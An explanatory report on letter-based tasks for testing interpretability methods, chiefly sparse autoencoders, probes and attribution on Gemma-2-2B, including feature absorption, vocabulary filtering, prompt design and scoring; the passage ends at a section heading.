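# Letter-based tasks for testing feature attribution in language models

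## What letter tasks are and why they are used to test interpretability methods

A letter task is a test that asks a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, about the letters in words, such as which letter "dog" begins with. The model usually answers this question correctly, although it never receives the letters of the word. The best-known letter task is the first-letter task, which asks for the first letter of one word after another.

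Researchers use letter tasks more to test their own methods than to study spelling. Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs, and it produces claims such as "this internal unit stands for words that begin with S". Most such claims are hard to check, but anyone can look up the right answer to a question about letters. For this reason, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), brought the first-letter task into research on sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking down a network's internal states. They did the work at LASR Labs, a London programme for AI safety research.

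### Why the letters are hidden from the model

Before a language model receives a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Tokens are frequent strings of characters, either whole words such as "cats" or pieces such as "uni" and "tion". The model receives only each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. If " dog" (with the space before it) were number 4,000 and " dig" number 17,000, the numbers would not show that the words share their first and last letters. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) describes the token as a symbol "with no internal structure".

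The model uses the number to look up a vector, the token's embedding, whose values come from training. To answer "D" correctly, the model must therefore rely on something it learned from indirect evidence spread over a lot of text. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trace that evidence partly to the way tokenizers split words and partly to spelling's links with meaning and grammar. Itzhak and Levy trained a separate network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone, and it correctly spelled about a third of the unseen tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

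So the network stores the letter somewhere, in a form that nobody designed. A method meant to uncover what a network represents should be able to find it.

### From the question to the answer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the model's vector at each token position the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and each layer reads it and adds its own output, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. At the position of " dog", the sum might come to include the information that the word is a noun, names an animal and starts with D. Parts of the network called attention heads copy information from one position to another. This is necessary here because the model answers at the end of the prompt and the word comes earlier.

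At that last position, the model turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. An exponential function converts the scores into probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If " D" has a logit of 14 and " T" a logit of 9, the model gives " D" about 148 (e^5) times the probability of " T".

Chanin and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A base model only continues text, so it may continue a bare question with another question. A few-shot prompt avoids this by showing some solved examples first. It might include "tartan" with the answer T and "mirth" with the answer M, then end just before the answer for "dog", so that the most likely continuation is a single letter.

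To test whether the vector at " dog" contains the letter, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal vectors, or activations. A probe for the letter D consists of a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$. Given an activation $a$, it computes $w \cdot a + b$ and classifies the token as starting with D if the result is above zero. Chanin and colleagues fitted their probes on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested them on the other 20 per cent, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising words. The vector $w$ also gives the direction in which the activations of D words differ from those of other words.

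A feature is a property that the model represents and a person can understand, such as "starts with S". A latent is a unit in a tool built to look for features. For example, latent 6510 in one sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B is active on most tokens that begin with S. Older papers often use "feature" for both. Chanin and colleagues separated the terms because a latent may not match a feature, and the first-letter task is meant to test whether it does.

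### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, since it needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $a$ as a list of latent values $f$, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU). The second line is the decoder. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the value of its latent, plus another constant vector. The SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Chanin and colleagues used existing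 SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had released.

With so many directions to choose from, there are endless ways to write the same activation, and most of them would be meaningless. The training objective narrows the choice. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write out, training minimises

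$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent values times a constant $\lambda$. A latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active per token and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The decoder columns keep a fixed length during training, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

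For example, an SAE might have three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can perfectly reconstruct the activation (3, 4) with values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. The third can do so alone with the value 5, for a penalty of 5, so the penalty favors the second reconstruction. If (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with D", the D latent is then inactive even though the activation contains the D direction. Chanin and colleagues found this happening in real SAEs and named it feature absorption.

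A good score on the training objective therefore does not prove that the latents match features. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of unlimited width could assign one latent to each possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal nothing about the model.

### Attribution and ablation

An SAE usually has dozens of active latents at the position of " dog", and most of them presumably have nothing to do with the letter. To find the ones that do, one can use ablation, which means setting a latent to zero, running the rest of the model again, and measuring how far the score for " D" falls. This measures the latent's effect on the model directly, but it takes a separate run for each latent.

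Attribution, in the narrower sense, estimates what each latent contributed without removing it. Most methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the latent changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the latent's value gives an estimate. For example, a latent with the value 10 and a gradient of 0.3 gets an attribution score of 3. Ablating it might lower the output by only 2, because the later layers do not respond linearly as the value falls to zero. The estimate is less accurate than ablation, but a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all latents. Chanin and colleagues used integrated gradients, a more careful variant that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value, because it is faster than running every ablation.

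Papers use "attribution" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) counts removal, or ablation, as one attribution technique, alongside gradients. That classification is reasonable, but a narrower sense that excludes ablation is more useful for testing, because ablation can then serve as a check on the attribution estimate.

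Zhang and colleagues also make a distinction that matters more for letter tasks, between feature attribution, which scores parts of the input such as pixels or words, and component attribution, which scores parts of the network itself. For the prompt about "dog", an input method would presumably give a high score to the word "dog", which is correct but uninformative. An internal method has to identify which latents at that position carried the letter. Most letter-task work is about internal methods, and its "features" are properties that the model represents, such as "starts with D", rather than words in the prompt.

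### Three kinds of ground truth

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't test an SAE by comparing its latents with such a list. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason the field relies on indirect measures of quality. He audited six of these measures and found that, at some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

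One solution is to use artificial data. For part of his audit, Chanin trained SAEs on artificial activations, each a mixture of directions from a known set of 16,384, so he could count exactly how many of the directions an SAE had recovered. But two of the six measures could not be used on these activations, which contain no words, because both require concepts that have names in ordinary language. Results on artificial activations also don't establish how well an SAE would work on a real model.

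Letter tasks use a real language model, but the ground truth is known only for one small family of properties. "Ground truth" can mean the correct label, the presence of information in the activations, or the mechanism that produces the answer, and evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The correct label depends only on the word. "Dog" begins with D regardless of what a model does, and a computer can label every alphabetic token in a vocabulary by reading its first character. The main advantage of these labels is that they are complete. Researchers commonly interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. If all of those texts contain words in a set S, the latent looks like a detector for S. This inspection can reveal false alarms but not misses, because the words the latent misses don't appear among those texts. Measuring recall, the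 share of words in S on which the latent is active, requires a full list of the words in S, and no such list exists for most interesting concepts.

Labels alone do not show that the model represents the letter, so researchers use probes. A probe that predicts the right letter for tokens outside its training set is good evidence that the information is in the model's activations. Together, the probe and the label also help locate a fault. For example, the token " short" begins with S, and a probe can read the S from its activation, but latent 6510, the SAE's apparent S detector, does not activate on it. The fault is therefore in the SAE's description, not in the model. Without the probe, an equally plausible explanation would be that the model had never learned how "short" begins.

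A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads, a limit that Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the activation at " dog" may well contain the last letter as well as the first. A probe for G could then succeed even if the model did not use that information to answer "D".

Researchers could settle such doubts if they knew which parts of the network hold the letter, which parts move it, and how it becomes a logit. In ordinary models they know only pieces of this. Chanin and colleagues ran a patching experiment on Gemma-2-2B, replacing activations at chosen places to see where the output depends on them. On a sample prompt, the letter information moved from the word to the last position at around layer 18. Beyond that depth, ablating a latent at the word has little effect because the information has already moved. The experiment shows roughly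 where and when the information moves, but not which features the attention heads read or how the early layers get from a token to its letter. Researchers therefore have no known correct ranking against which to check an attribution method's ranking of the latents at " dog". They can compare its ranking with ablations, which provide evidence about the mechanism but not a full account of it.

Chanin and colleagues chose this task mainly because it has complete labels. They thought most earlier demonstrations of SAEs had used either toy models or concepts for which nobody could verify precision and recall. They were also thinking of safety. Someone monitoring a model through a latent for deceptive behaviour needs to know how often that latent fails to activate when it should, and there is no complete list of deceptive sentences to check it against. It also helped that Gemma-2-2B names first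 letters reliably for both short and long tokens, whereas its spelling of whole words gets worse as they get longer. This reliability matters because a method can hardly be faulted for missing information that the model lacks.

Letters may not be representative. Spelling is an unusual skill for language models because they never receive characters, and an SAE that handles letters badly might do better with other concepts. Researchers still use the task, but have begun to add other tests. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports first-letter results for a new SAE design on GPT-2, alongside results from a similar test on families of concepts.

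## Choosing the words from the model's vocabulary

A first-letter experiment needs a list of words and their first letters. Researchers could use a dictionary, but they usually start from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which saves them from having to decide which words are typical.

Chanin and colleagues selected their words in roughly these steps:

1. Take every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary.
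2. Keep the entries that contain only the 26 English letters, in either case, with or without one space in front.
3. Label each entry with its first letter, ignoring the space and the case.
4. Put 80 per cent of the entries in a training set and 20 per cent in a test set.

In *SAE Spelling*, the code lasr-spelling published for their paper, the function get_alpha_tokens() filters the tokens. The documentation says it keeps alphabetic tokens, but "alphabetic" needs care in anyone's own version because Python's standard test for letters, isalpha(), accepts é and Chinese characters. It also accepts Ġ, the symbol that GPT-2's tokenizer and many later ones write in place of a leading space. A program that doesn't turn Ġ back into a space would keep "Ġdog" and label it Ġ instead of D.

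The filter can keep most of a vocabulary. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, a study of an older open model, applied the same rule and kept 46,893 of 50,257 tokens (93 per cent). Sato and Sasano trained their own tokenizer on English web text and kept 42,875 of 50,256 (85 per cent).

### Single tokens and leading spaces

Using only words that are single tokens makes the experiment simpler. If " dog" is one token, there is one position at which to read the activation and one at which to ablate a latent. A tokenizer might split "unicorn" into "uni" and "corn". The U is then in the first token, but the model may combine information about the whole word at the second, so an experimenter would have to examine both. Tokenizers give single tokens mainly to frequent strings, so this restriction excludes most long or unusual words.

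The leading space matters because " dog" and "dog" are separate vocabulary entries. The first appears in "the dog", and the second appears where no space comes before it, such as after an opening bracket or inside a longer word like "bulldog". A filter that rejected tokens containing spaces would remove the usual form of most English words.

The two forms can also differ in how much the model learns about their letters. Sato and Sasano trained a small model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, using a tokenizer whose tokens had at most three letters. They then trained a probe to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. When that letter came first in the token, the probe was right 73.8 per cent of the time for tokens without a leading space, but only 49.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, for tokens with one.

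The likely reason is that the order in which the tokenizer joins characters limits which pieces can follow one another within a word. A token without a leading space often continues a word, so the piece before it gives a clue to its first letter, while a token with a leading space starts a new word, and in random text nothing before it helps. Real text offers other clues, so models may still be able to learn how " dog" begins. The result is a good reason to report scores for the two kinds of token separately as well as together.

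### What the filter keeps and drops

The table applies the rule to some typical entries. The last is a real token, number 19979 in the vocabulary discussed in *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a post about patterns in embeddings.

| Vocabulary entry | Kept? | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| " dog" | yes | D | letters after one leading space |
| "dog" | yes | D | a different token with the same label |
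| "SHORT" | yes | S | case does not affect the label |
| " Meg" | yes | M | a name, but all letters |
| "han" | yes | H | a fragment, but all letters |
| " maison" | yes | M | a French word without accents |
| " D" | yes | D | a single letter, the same as its own answer |
| " café" | no | none | é is not one of the 26 letters |
| "'s" | no | none | contains an apostrophe |
| " 2017" | no | none | contains digits |
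| 512 spaces | no | none | contains no letter |

The rule uses only a token's characters, so it does not distinguish words from fragments. The token "han" gets an H even where it comes from the middle of "merchant". This labelling fits at least one latent that Chanin and colleagues examined, from the layer 0 SAE, which responds to tokens that begin with a lower-case L. Among the texts that activate it most are the Serbo-Croatian word "naplaćuje", where it is active on "la", and the name "Søli", where it is active on "li". In both cases the L is in the middle of the word but at the start of the token. Deeper in the model, where the activation contains more of the context, the label might not match what a latent responds to.

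Whether a foreign word is kept depends on its accents, which have little to do with whether the model has learned the word. Rare tokens are also kept. Training gives the model little evidence about their spelling, so a wrong answer may come from the model rather than the method under test. Removing these tokens would reduce this ambiguity, but it would also hide some of the errors the test is meant to detect. In a discussion of their paper, Chanin and colleagues said that absorption occurs in, among other places, rare tokens that translate a common word. They had also seen a latent for "assistance" that was weakly active on "help" and absorbed both first letters, A and H.

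Some experiments need a stricter list. The GPT-J study altered the model's information about a word's first letter, then tested whether the model could still define the word. A fragment has no definition, so the study used only whole English words and left out names, acronyms, abbreviations and tokens in capitals.

### Common and rare letters

Like English words, tokens are not spread evenly across the 26 possible first letters. The most common first letter in GPT-J's filtered vocabulary is S, which begins 4,266 tokens, while the other 42,627 begin with something else. An even split would give each letter about 1,800 tokens.

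One consequence is that plain accuracy says little. A probe for S that answered "no" to every token would be right 91 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the tokens classified as S that really begin with S:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The probe that always answers "no" has a recall of zero and gets an F1 of zero.

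The imbalance also affects the probes. In the GPT-J study, the constant $b$ was negative for all 26 first-letter probes, so each probe outputs "no" unless the activation gives enough evidence for its letter. The authors attribute this to the surplus of negative examples.

The weight vectors also differed in length, and those for Q, X, Y and Z were the shortest. The authors added multiples of these vectors to token embeddings to make GPT-J name a different first letter. This failed in 18 of 300 trials, and 16 of the failures involved one of those four letters. Scaling all the vectors to the same length raised the success rate from 94 to 98 per cent. Anyone who uses probe vectors in an intervention should probably do the same, or the intervention will be weaker for some letters than for others.

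Chanin and colleagues combine the scores for the 26 letters by taking the mean F1, which gives X the same weight as S. Scores for rare letters are noisy. If a letter had only 100 tokens, about 20 of them would be in the test set, and one extra miss would lower its recall by 5 percentage points. GPT-J has 4,266 S tokens, so one extra miss would lower the recall for S by about 0.1 points. Pooling all tokens before computing the score avoids the noise, but then a method could fail completely on X and its score would barely change. A score for each letter is more informative than either average, particularly since F1 can vary a good deal between letters.

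*What Do Tokens Know About Their Characters and How Do They Know It?* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) trained probes to detect whether a token contains a given letter. According to Sato and Sasano, the high accuracies in its main table are mistakenly those for the letter Z alone, and the average accuracies over the whole alphabet are lower and close to what Sato and Sasano found.

### Relatives in the training and test sets

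The split is meant to stop a probe from succeeding by memorising words, but a vocabulary contains many near-copies of the same word, such as "short", " short", "Short" and "SHORT". If the split is random, each near-copy has an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set. For a test token with three near-copies, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99 per cent.

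The model tends to represent variants of the same word similarly. Chanin and colleagues found one latent that is active on variants of "short" and describe another kind that would activate on "Snake", "SNAKE" and " snakes". A probe trained on "Short" and "SHORT" could therefore classify " short" correctly because its representation resembles theirs, even if the probe has not learned a general direction for S.

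This probably inflates probe scores without fully explaining them. A linear probe on GPT-J's embeddings has 4,096 weights and one constant, while 80 per cent of the filtered vocabulary is about 37,500 tokens. The probe has too few weights to store a separate answer for every word, so it must pick up something that many S words share to do well on most of them.

Even slightly inflated probe accuracy would affect the judgement of an SAE, which counts against the SAE any letter that it misses and the probe reads. If the probe has instead recognised a word related to one in its training set, the activation may contain no separate information about the letter S for the SAE to miss, and the SAE looks worse than it is.

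A better split keeps related tokens on the same side. The simplest version removes the leading space, converts tokens to lower case, and keeps those that become identical together, but it does not connect "snake" with "snakes". A stricter split groups words by their dictionary form, as Itzhak and Levy did with the lemma filter for their spelling probe. Chanin and colleagues mention only the proportions of their split, so related tokens on both sides may well have raised their probe scores. They did evaluate both the probes and the SAE latents on the test tokens only. The GPT-J study calculated F1 over all 46,893 tokens, which presumably included those used for training.

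### Different models, different words

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, so the same filter produces different lists. If a word is a single token for one model but two tokens for another, only the first model is tested on it. The vocabularies of GPT-J and of Sato and Sasano's model differ in size by one entry, but the filter kept about 4,000 more tokens from GPT-J's.

Two models that encode letters equally well can score differently if they are tested on different mixes of tokens. Sato and Sasano compared accuracy across token lengths, again with probes for whether a token contains a letter. For a small model they trained on ordinary web text, the probes were right 80.4 per cent of the time on tokens of up to three letters, but only 62.3 per cent on tokens of seven or more. The long tokens made up 42.7 per cent of the filtered vocabulary and the short ones 10.9 per cent, so the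 model would have scored higher on a mix with more short tokens.

Length caused a second problem in that task. A long token is more likely to contain an E than a short one, and *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* points out that a token's length is easy to recover from its embedding, so a probe can gain accuracy by estimating length. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of positive and negative examples, the accuracy for GPT-J fell from 88.0 to 84.0 per cent. The first-letter task largely avoids this problem because every token has exactly one first letter, whatever its length.

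Chanin and colleagues ran their test on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have different vocabularies, so a difference in score between these models could come from the models, the SAEs or the words. Comparisons within one model are safer because different SAE designs can be tested on the same tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, reports less absorption for its new design than for ordinary SAEs on both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. To compare across models, a researcher could keep only the words that are single tokens in all of them, though this would favour common words even more.

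### Vocabulary or running text

One could take every alphabetic token in a large sample of ordinary text instead of sampling from the vocabulary. The text would contain " the" thousands of times and many vocabulary entries not at all. Scores would then reflect how often a latent is right on ordinary text, and short function words would count for far more than in a vocabulary sample, where each token counts once.

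A latent's recall on the vocabulary can differ greatly from its recall in text. Suppose a latent is active on 95 of the 100 tokens that begin with some letter, but the five it misses make up 40 per cent of that letter's occurrences in text. Its recall is 95 per cent on the vocabulary and 60 per cent in text. If the five missed tokens were rare, its recall in text could be close to 100 per cent.

SAEs are trained on running text. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) points out that this data is unbalanced, since certain short combinations of neighbouring tokens occur far more often than specific patterns across a longer context. Reconstructing those frequent combinations well lowers an SAE's training loss more than handling a token that appears once in a million words. A test on the vocabulary weights common and rare tokens equally, so it partly tests the SAE on tokens that had little influence on its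 training.

The vocabulary is still the better choice for finding gaps, because a sample of text can't be used to find a miss on a token it doesn't contain. Running text is better for estimating how often the gaps matter, and it shows each token in many contexts, while the standard prompt always uses the same kind of sentence. An easy compromise is to run the test on the vocabulary and then weight each token by its frequency in text. This corrects for how often people use a word, but not for the contexts in which they use it.

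## Writing the few-shot prompt and scoring the answer

Each word from the list goes into the same short sentence. Chanin and colleagues used the template "{token} has the first letter: {capital letter}". For the example words they filled in both blanks, and for the word under test they left out the letter. A prompt with two examples has three lines:

| Line of the prompt | Role |
|---|---|
| tartan has the first letter: T | solved example |
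| mirth has the first letter: M | solved example |
| dog has the first letter: | question |

Researchers read the activation at the subject token, " dog" in the last line of the prompt, and give it to both the probe and the SAE. They read the logits at the answer position, which is the final colon. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so the logits at the colon are its scores for each token that could follow the prompt, and " D" should have the highest.

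The prompt must not end with a space, because the expected token " D" already contains one. After a trailing space, the natural continuation would be "D", a separate vocabulary entry, so an experiment that read the logit of " D" would measure the wrong token.

### Why the model needs examples

Given only "Dog has the first letter:", a base model might give a high probability to " d", a quotation mark, a line break or " the letter D". The two examples show that each line ends with a space and one capital letter, which makes " D" much more likely than other ways of giving the same answer.

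A chat model would probably need fewer examples because it has been trained to follow instructions, but researchers also need SAEs that fit the model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of the base version of Gemma-2-2B. The only instruction-tuned model it covers is the larger Gemma-2-9B. An SAE trained on a base model may describe the chat version's activations less accurately, which would make it hard to tell whether a missed letter came from a flaw in the SAE or from the mismatch.

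The answer has to be a single token because the experiments compare one set of logits before and after a change to the model. With a two-token answer, the second token's logit would depend on the first token, and the experimenter would have to combine scores from two positions. Letters easily meet this requirement, unlike many other concepts. Chanin and colleagues list the single-token requirement among the drawbacks of measuring absorption through ablation, along with the need for a task that the model performs consistently.

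*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of Gemma-2-2B on several few-shot tasks, also requires single-token answers, and it keeps only examples that the unmodified model predicts correctly. This prevents the model's errors from counting against the method under test, but it also limits the results to words the model gets right, so the unmodified model's accuracy is 100 per cent by construction.

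Writing every answer as a capital letter gives "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" the same correct token, " D". If the examples mixed cases, both " d" and " D" would be reasonable answers for "dog", and the model would split its probability between them.

### Choosing the examples

Chanin and colleagues illustrate their prompt with two examples, but they used ten, drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, to test the model's accuracy. More examples make the required format clearer, but they also slow each run and increase the chance that the correct letter has already appeared in the prompt.

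The chance that a few-shot example shares the subject token's first letter differs a lot between letters. In GPT-J's vocabulary, 9 per cent of the alphabetic tokens begin with S, so ten random examples would include at least one S word about 61 per cent of the time. For a letter with only 100 tokens, the chance would be about 2 per cent. If the model tends to repeat letters it has just seen, it will do better on S than on X even if it has learned both equally well. An experimenter can check for this by leaving out examples that share the subject token's first letter and seeing whether the scores change.

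The prompt can also use the same examples for every word. All the subject tokens then have the same context, which makes their activations easier to compare, but any peculiarity of an example word such as "tartan" or "mirth" affects every result. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses a compromise that would also suit letter tasks. Each of its four few-shot tasks has 1,000 prompt families, and each family has 50 questions and its own fixed template, examples or mapping.

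The examples can affect the activation at " dog" as well as the answer. Attention heads can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the activation at " dog" can't depend on the words "has the first letter" that follow it. Only the examples before " dog" suggest that its spelling matters. Because of them, the activation may contain the information that this is a list of first letters, and the model may represent the D more strongly. The embedding of " dog" is the same in any context, so the examples affect the activation only after attention has moved information from the earlier lines.

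The comparison between the probe and the SAE is still fair because both receive the same activations, but their scores might not hold for the same words in ordinary sentences.

### Other versions of the question

In the lasr-spelling code, the function create_icl_prompt() builds the prompt, and a separate function determines the form of the answer. The first-letter task uses first_letter_formatter(). Replacing it with spelling_formatter() makes the model spell the whole word, and the SpellingGrader class scores the result.

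Spelling the whole word tests much more of what the model has learned, including the order of the letters, but it is less convenient for testing attribution because the answer spans several tokens. Once the model has produced the D of "dog", it reads that D when predicting the O, so a latent could affect the O directly or through the D.

A yes/no question, such as whether "dog" begins with D, has a single-token answer and tests for one letter, which is also what a single latent is supposed to detect. An experimenter could score it by subtracting the logit of " No" from that of " Yes". But guessing is right half the time, and a model may favour "yes" whatever the question. If the experimenter picked the letter at random, "no" would be correct in 25 of 26 cases, so they would need to choose questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The model also has to compare the D in the question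 with the word, so some of the attribution would go to latents involved in that comparison, which the first-letter task does not need.

The remaining version uses 26 linear probes, one for each letter, instead of the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues compare these probes with SAE latents. In lasr-spelling, train_binary_probe() trains one such probe and train_multi_probe() trains several. The probes work at any depth, including the late layers where ablation at the subject token has little effect, but they can't test whether the model uses the letter. They can give a positive result for two letters at once, or for none, whereas a comparison of 26 logits always puts one letter first.

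### How often Gemma-2-2B is right

Chanin and colleagues first asked whether Gemma-2-2B could name first letters and spell, and then which latents its performance depended on.

The first step used every token in the probes' held-out set, with ten examples in each prompt. First-letter accuracy stayed high even for the longest tokens, which had about 12 characters, while full-spelling accuracy fell with length.

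The fall could occur even if the model has learned as much about long words as about short ones. If a spelling counts as correct only when every letter is right, longer words give the model more chances to fail. A model that got each letter right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would spell 94 per cent of three-letter words correctly, but only 78 per cent of twelve-letter words. A score for each letter position would show whether later letters are also harder.

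First-letter accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it is too coarse to measure the effect of one latent. It depends only on which letter the model scores highest, so ablating a latent could remove half of D's lead over the other letters without changing the accuracy.

### The letter margin

To measure the size of that lead, Chanin and colleagues subtract the average logit of the wrong letters from the logit of the correct one. This report calls the result the letter margin:

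$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

Here $g[l]$ is the logit of the capital letter $l$ at the answer position, $y$ is the correct letter, and the sum is over the other 25. Because the margin uses logits, it still changes measurably when the model is almost certain. If the logit for " D" is 10 higher than that of every other letter, the model's probability for " D" is already close to 100 per cent, so increasing the lead to 12 would hardly affect the probability but would raise the margin by 2.

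Suppose the logits after the "dog" prompt are 14 for D, 9 for T, 8 for M and 4 for each of the other 23 letters. (These numbers are invented, with T and M set higher because they have just appeared as answers.) The logits of the 25 wrong letters add up to 9 + 8 + 23 × 4 = 109, so their average is 4.36 and the letter margin is 14 − 4.36 = 9.64.

Another version subtracts only the highest wrong logit:

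$$m_{\max} = g[y] - \max_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

In the example, this gives 14 − 9 = 5. The two versions can react very differently to a change in the model, as these invented cases show:

| Case | D | T | M | Each of the other 23 | $m$ | $m_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 14 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9.64 | 5 |
| T rises by 6 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 9.40 | −1 |
| The other 23 rise by 4 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5.96 | 5 |
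| Every letter falls by 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9.64 | 5 |

When T rises by 6, the model ranks T above the correct letter, but the letter margin falls by only 0.24 because T is only one of the 25 letters averaged. The maximum version falls by 6 and becomes negative. A negative value always means that some wrong letter has a higher logit than the correct one. When the other 23 letters rise, the letter margin falls by 3.68, but the maximum version does not change.

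Chanin and colleagues acknowledge a case for the maximum version, which detects when a model has become confident in a wrong letter. They didn't expect this to matter much for their purpose, because ablating a latent that carries the letter should mainly make the model less confident in the correct answer, which lowers both versions.

To check, they calculated absorption rates (roughly, how often a more specific latent represents the letter when the main latent doesn't activate) with both versions for the Gemma Scope SAEs in layers 0 to 3. The curves had almost the same shape, and the letter margin gave slightly lower rates. They concluded that either version was good enough for what they consider a rough estimate. The check covers four layers and compares averages, so the two versions could still give different results for individual words.

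The choice may matter more for other experiments. If the aim is to make the model answer T instead of D, the maximum version shows directly whether D still scores highest. The average is easier to work with for gradient-based attribution because it gives each wrong letter a fixed weight. The maximum version puts all the weight on the highest-scoring wrong letter and shifts it abruptly when a different wrong letter scores highest. Which wrong letter scores highest might also depend on the examples in the prompt.

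### Features for the task

To answer " D", the model needs to represent the task as well as the letter. The words "has the first letter" help, but few-shot prompts work even when they don't name the task. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) studied how this happens in Gemma-1 2B, a predecessor of the model in the first-letter experiments. Its prompts had the form "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where only the examples show that the model should give the opposite.

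Earlier work showed that a single vector, called a task vector, can replace the examples in a prompt. Researchers compute it by averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts for the same task. When they add it to the activations on a prompt without examples, the model still performs the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know which SAE latents make up such a vector.

Passing the vector through the SAE activated more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant, partly because the vector is an average over many prompts, whereas SAEs train on individual activations. The researchers therefore started from these latents and adjusted their values to improve the model's answers on prompts without examples, with a penalty for using many latents. This removed 50 to 80 per cent of the latents across several models and SAEs while preserving the vector's effect.

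Many of the remaining latents were "task-execution features", which are most active just before the model has to complete the task. In the few-shot prompts, 90 per cent of their total activation was on the arrows. They are also active in ordinary text. In "hot and cold", for example, an antonym feature is active on "and", before "cold" appears.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features, which are active mainly on the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" and "small". These outputs accounted for 97 per cent of the features' activation. Ablating the features usually made the matching task-execution features much less active, although the effect was weak for two of the tasks. The detection features therefore seem to register which task the examples demonstrate, and later layers seem to use that information to activate the execution features at the next arrow.

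In the first-letter prompt, the final colon acts as the last arrow. By analogy, detection features should appear on the " T" and " M" of the examples, and an execution feature for "give the first letter" should appear at the colon. This extrapolates from tasks such as antonyms and translation, but it would explain why an attribution method might give high scores to latents that contain no information about "dog". If ablating the execution feature makes the model continue the line in some other way, the logit of " D" falls just as it would if the model had lost the letter.

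The letter margin removes part of this effect. A task feature that raises all 26 capitals equally leaves the margin unchanged, as in the last row of the table above. But if retrieving the D from " dog" also requires the task feature, ablating it will lower D relative to the other letters, and the margin will fall. The attribution score would then be correct, because the answer depends on that feature, but it would be a mistake to interpret the feature as a letter feature.

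Chanin and colleagues measured effects only at the subject token, which probably avoids most task features. In the experiments on Gemma-1 2B, only about 3 per cent of the activation of each type of task feature occurred on the input words. A method that ranks latents over the whole prompt, or at the colon, is much more likely to pick up task features.

Changing the prompt can distinguish a feature for D from a feature for the task. Changing "dog" to "cat" should switch off the D feature but leave the task feature active. Replacing the examples with ones for a different task should do the opposite. The new task should not be too similar, since Kharlapenko and colleagues found that related tasks, such as translation from different languages, partly share features. Antonyms would therefore be a safer choice than last letters, which might leave some first-letter task features active.

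Attribution may also come from copying. When Kharlapenko and colleagues scored only the last answer in each prompt, their estimates for task features were often misleading. They suspected that either gradients became too weak or the parts of the model that copy earlier text influenced the last answer too much. They therefore scored every answer except the first, which made the task features stand out more clearly. The same change would be easy to make in a first-letter prompt, where the examples already contain the correct letters.

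## What models know about the letters in their tokens

Correct answers to the first-letter prompt show that the model has stored the letter, but not where or in what form. Researchers first looked in the embeddings, because a token's embedding, like its spelling, is the same in every context.

### Spelling tokens from their embeddings

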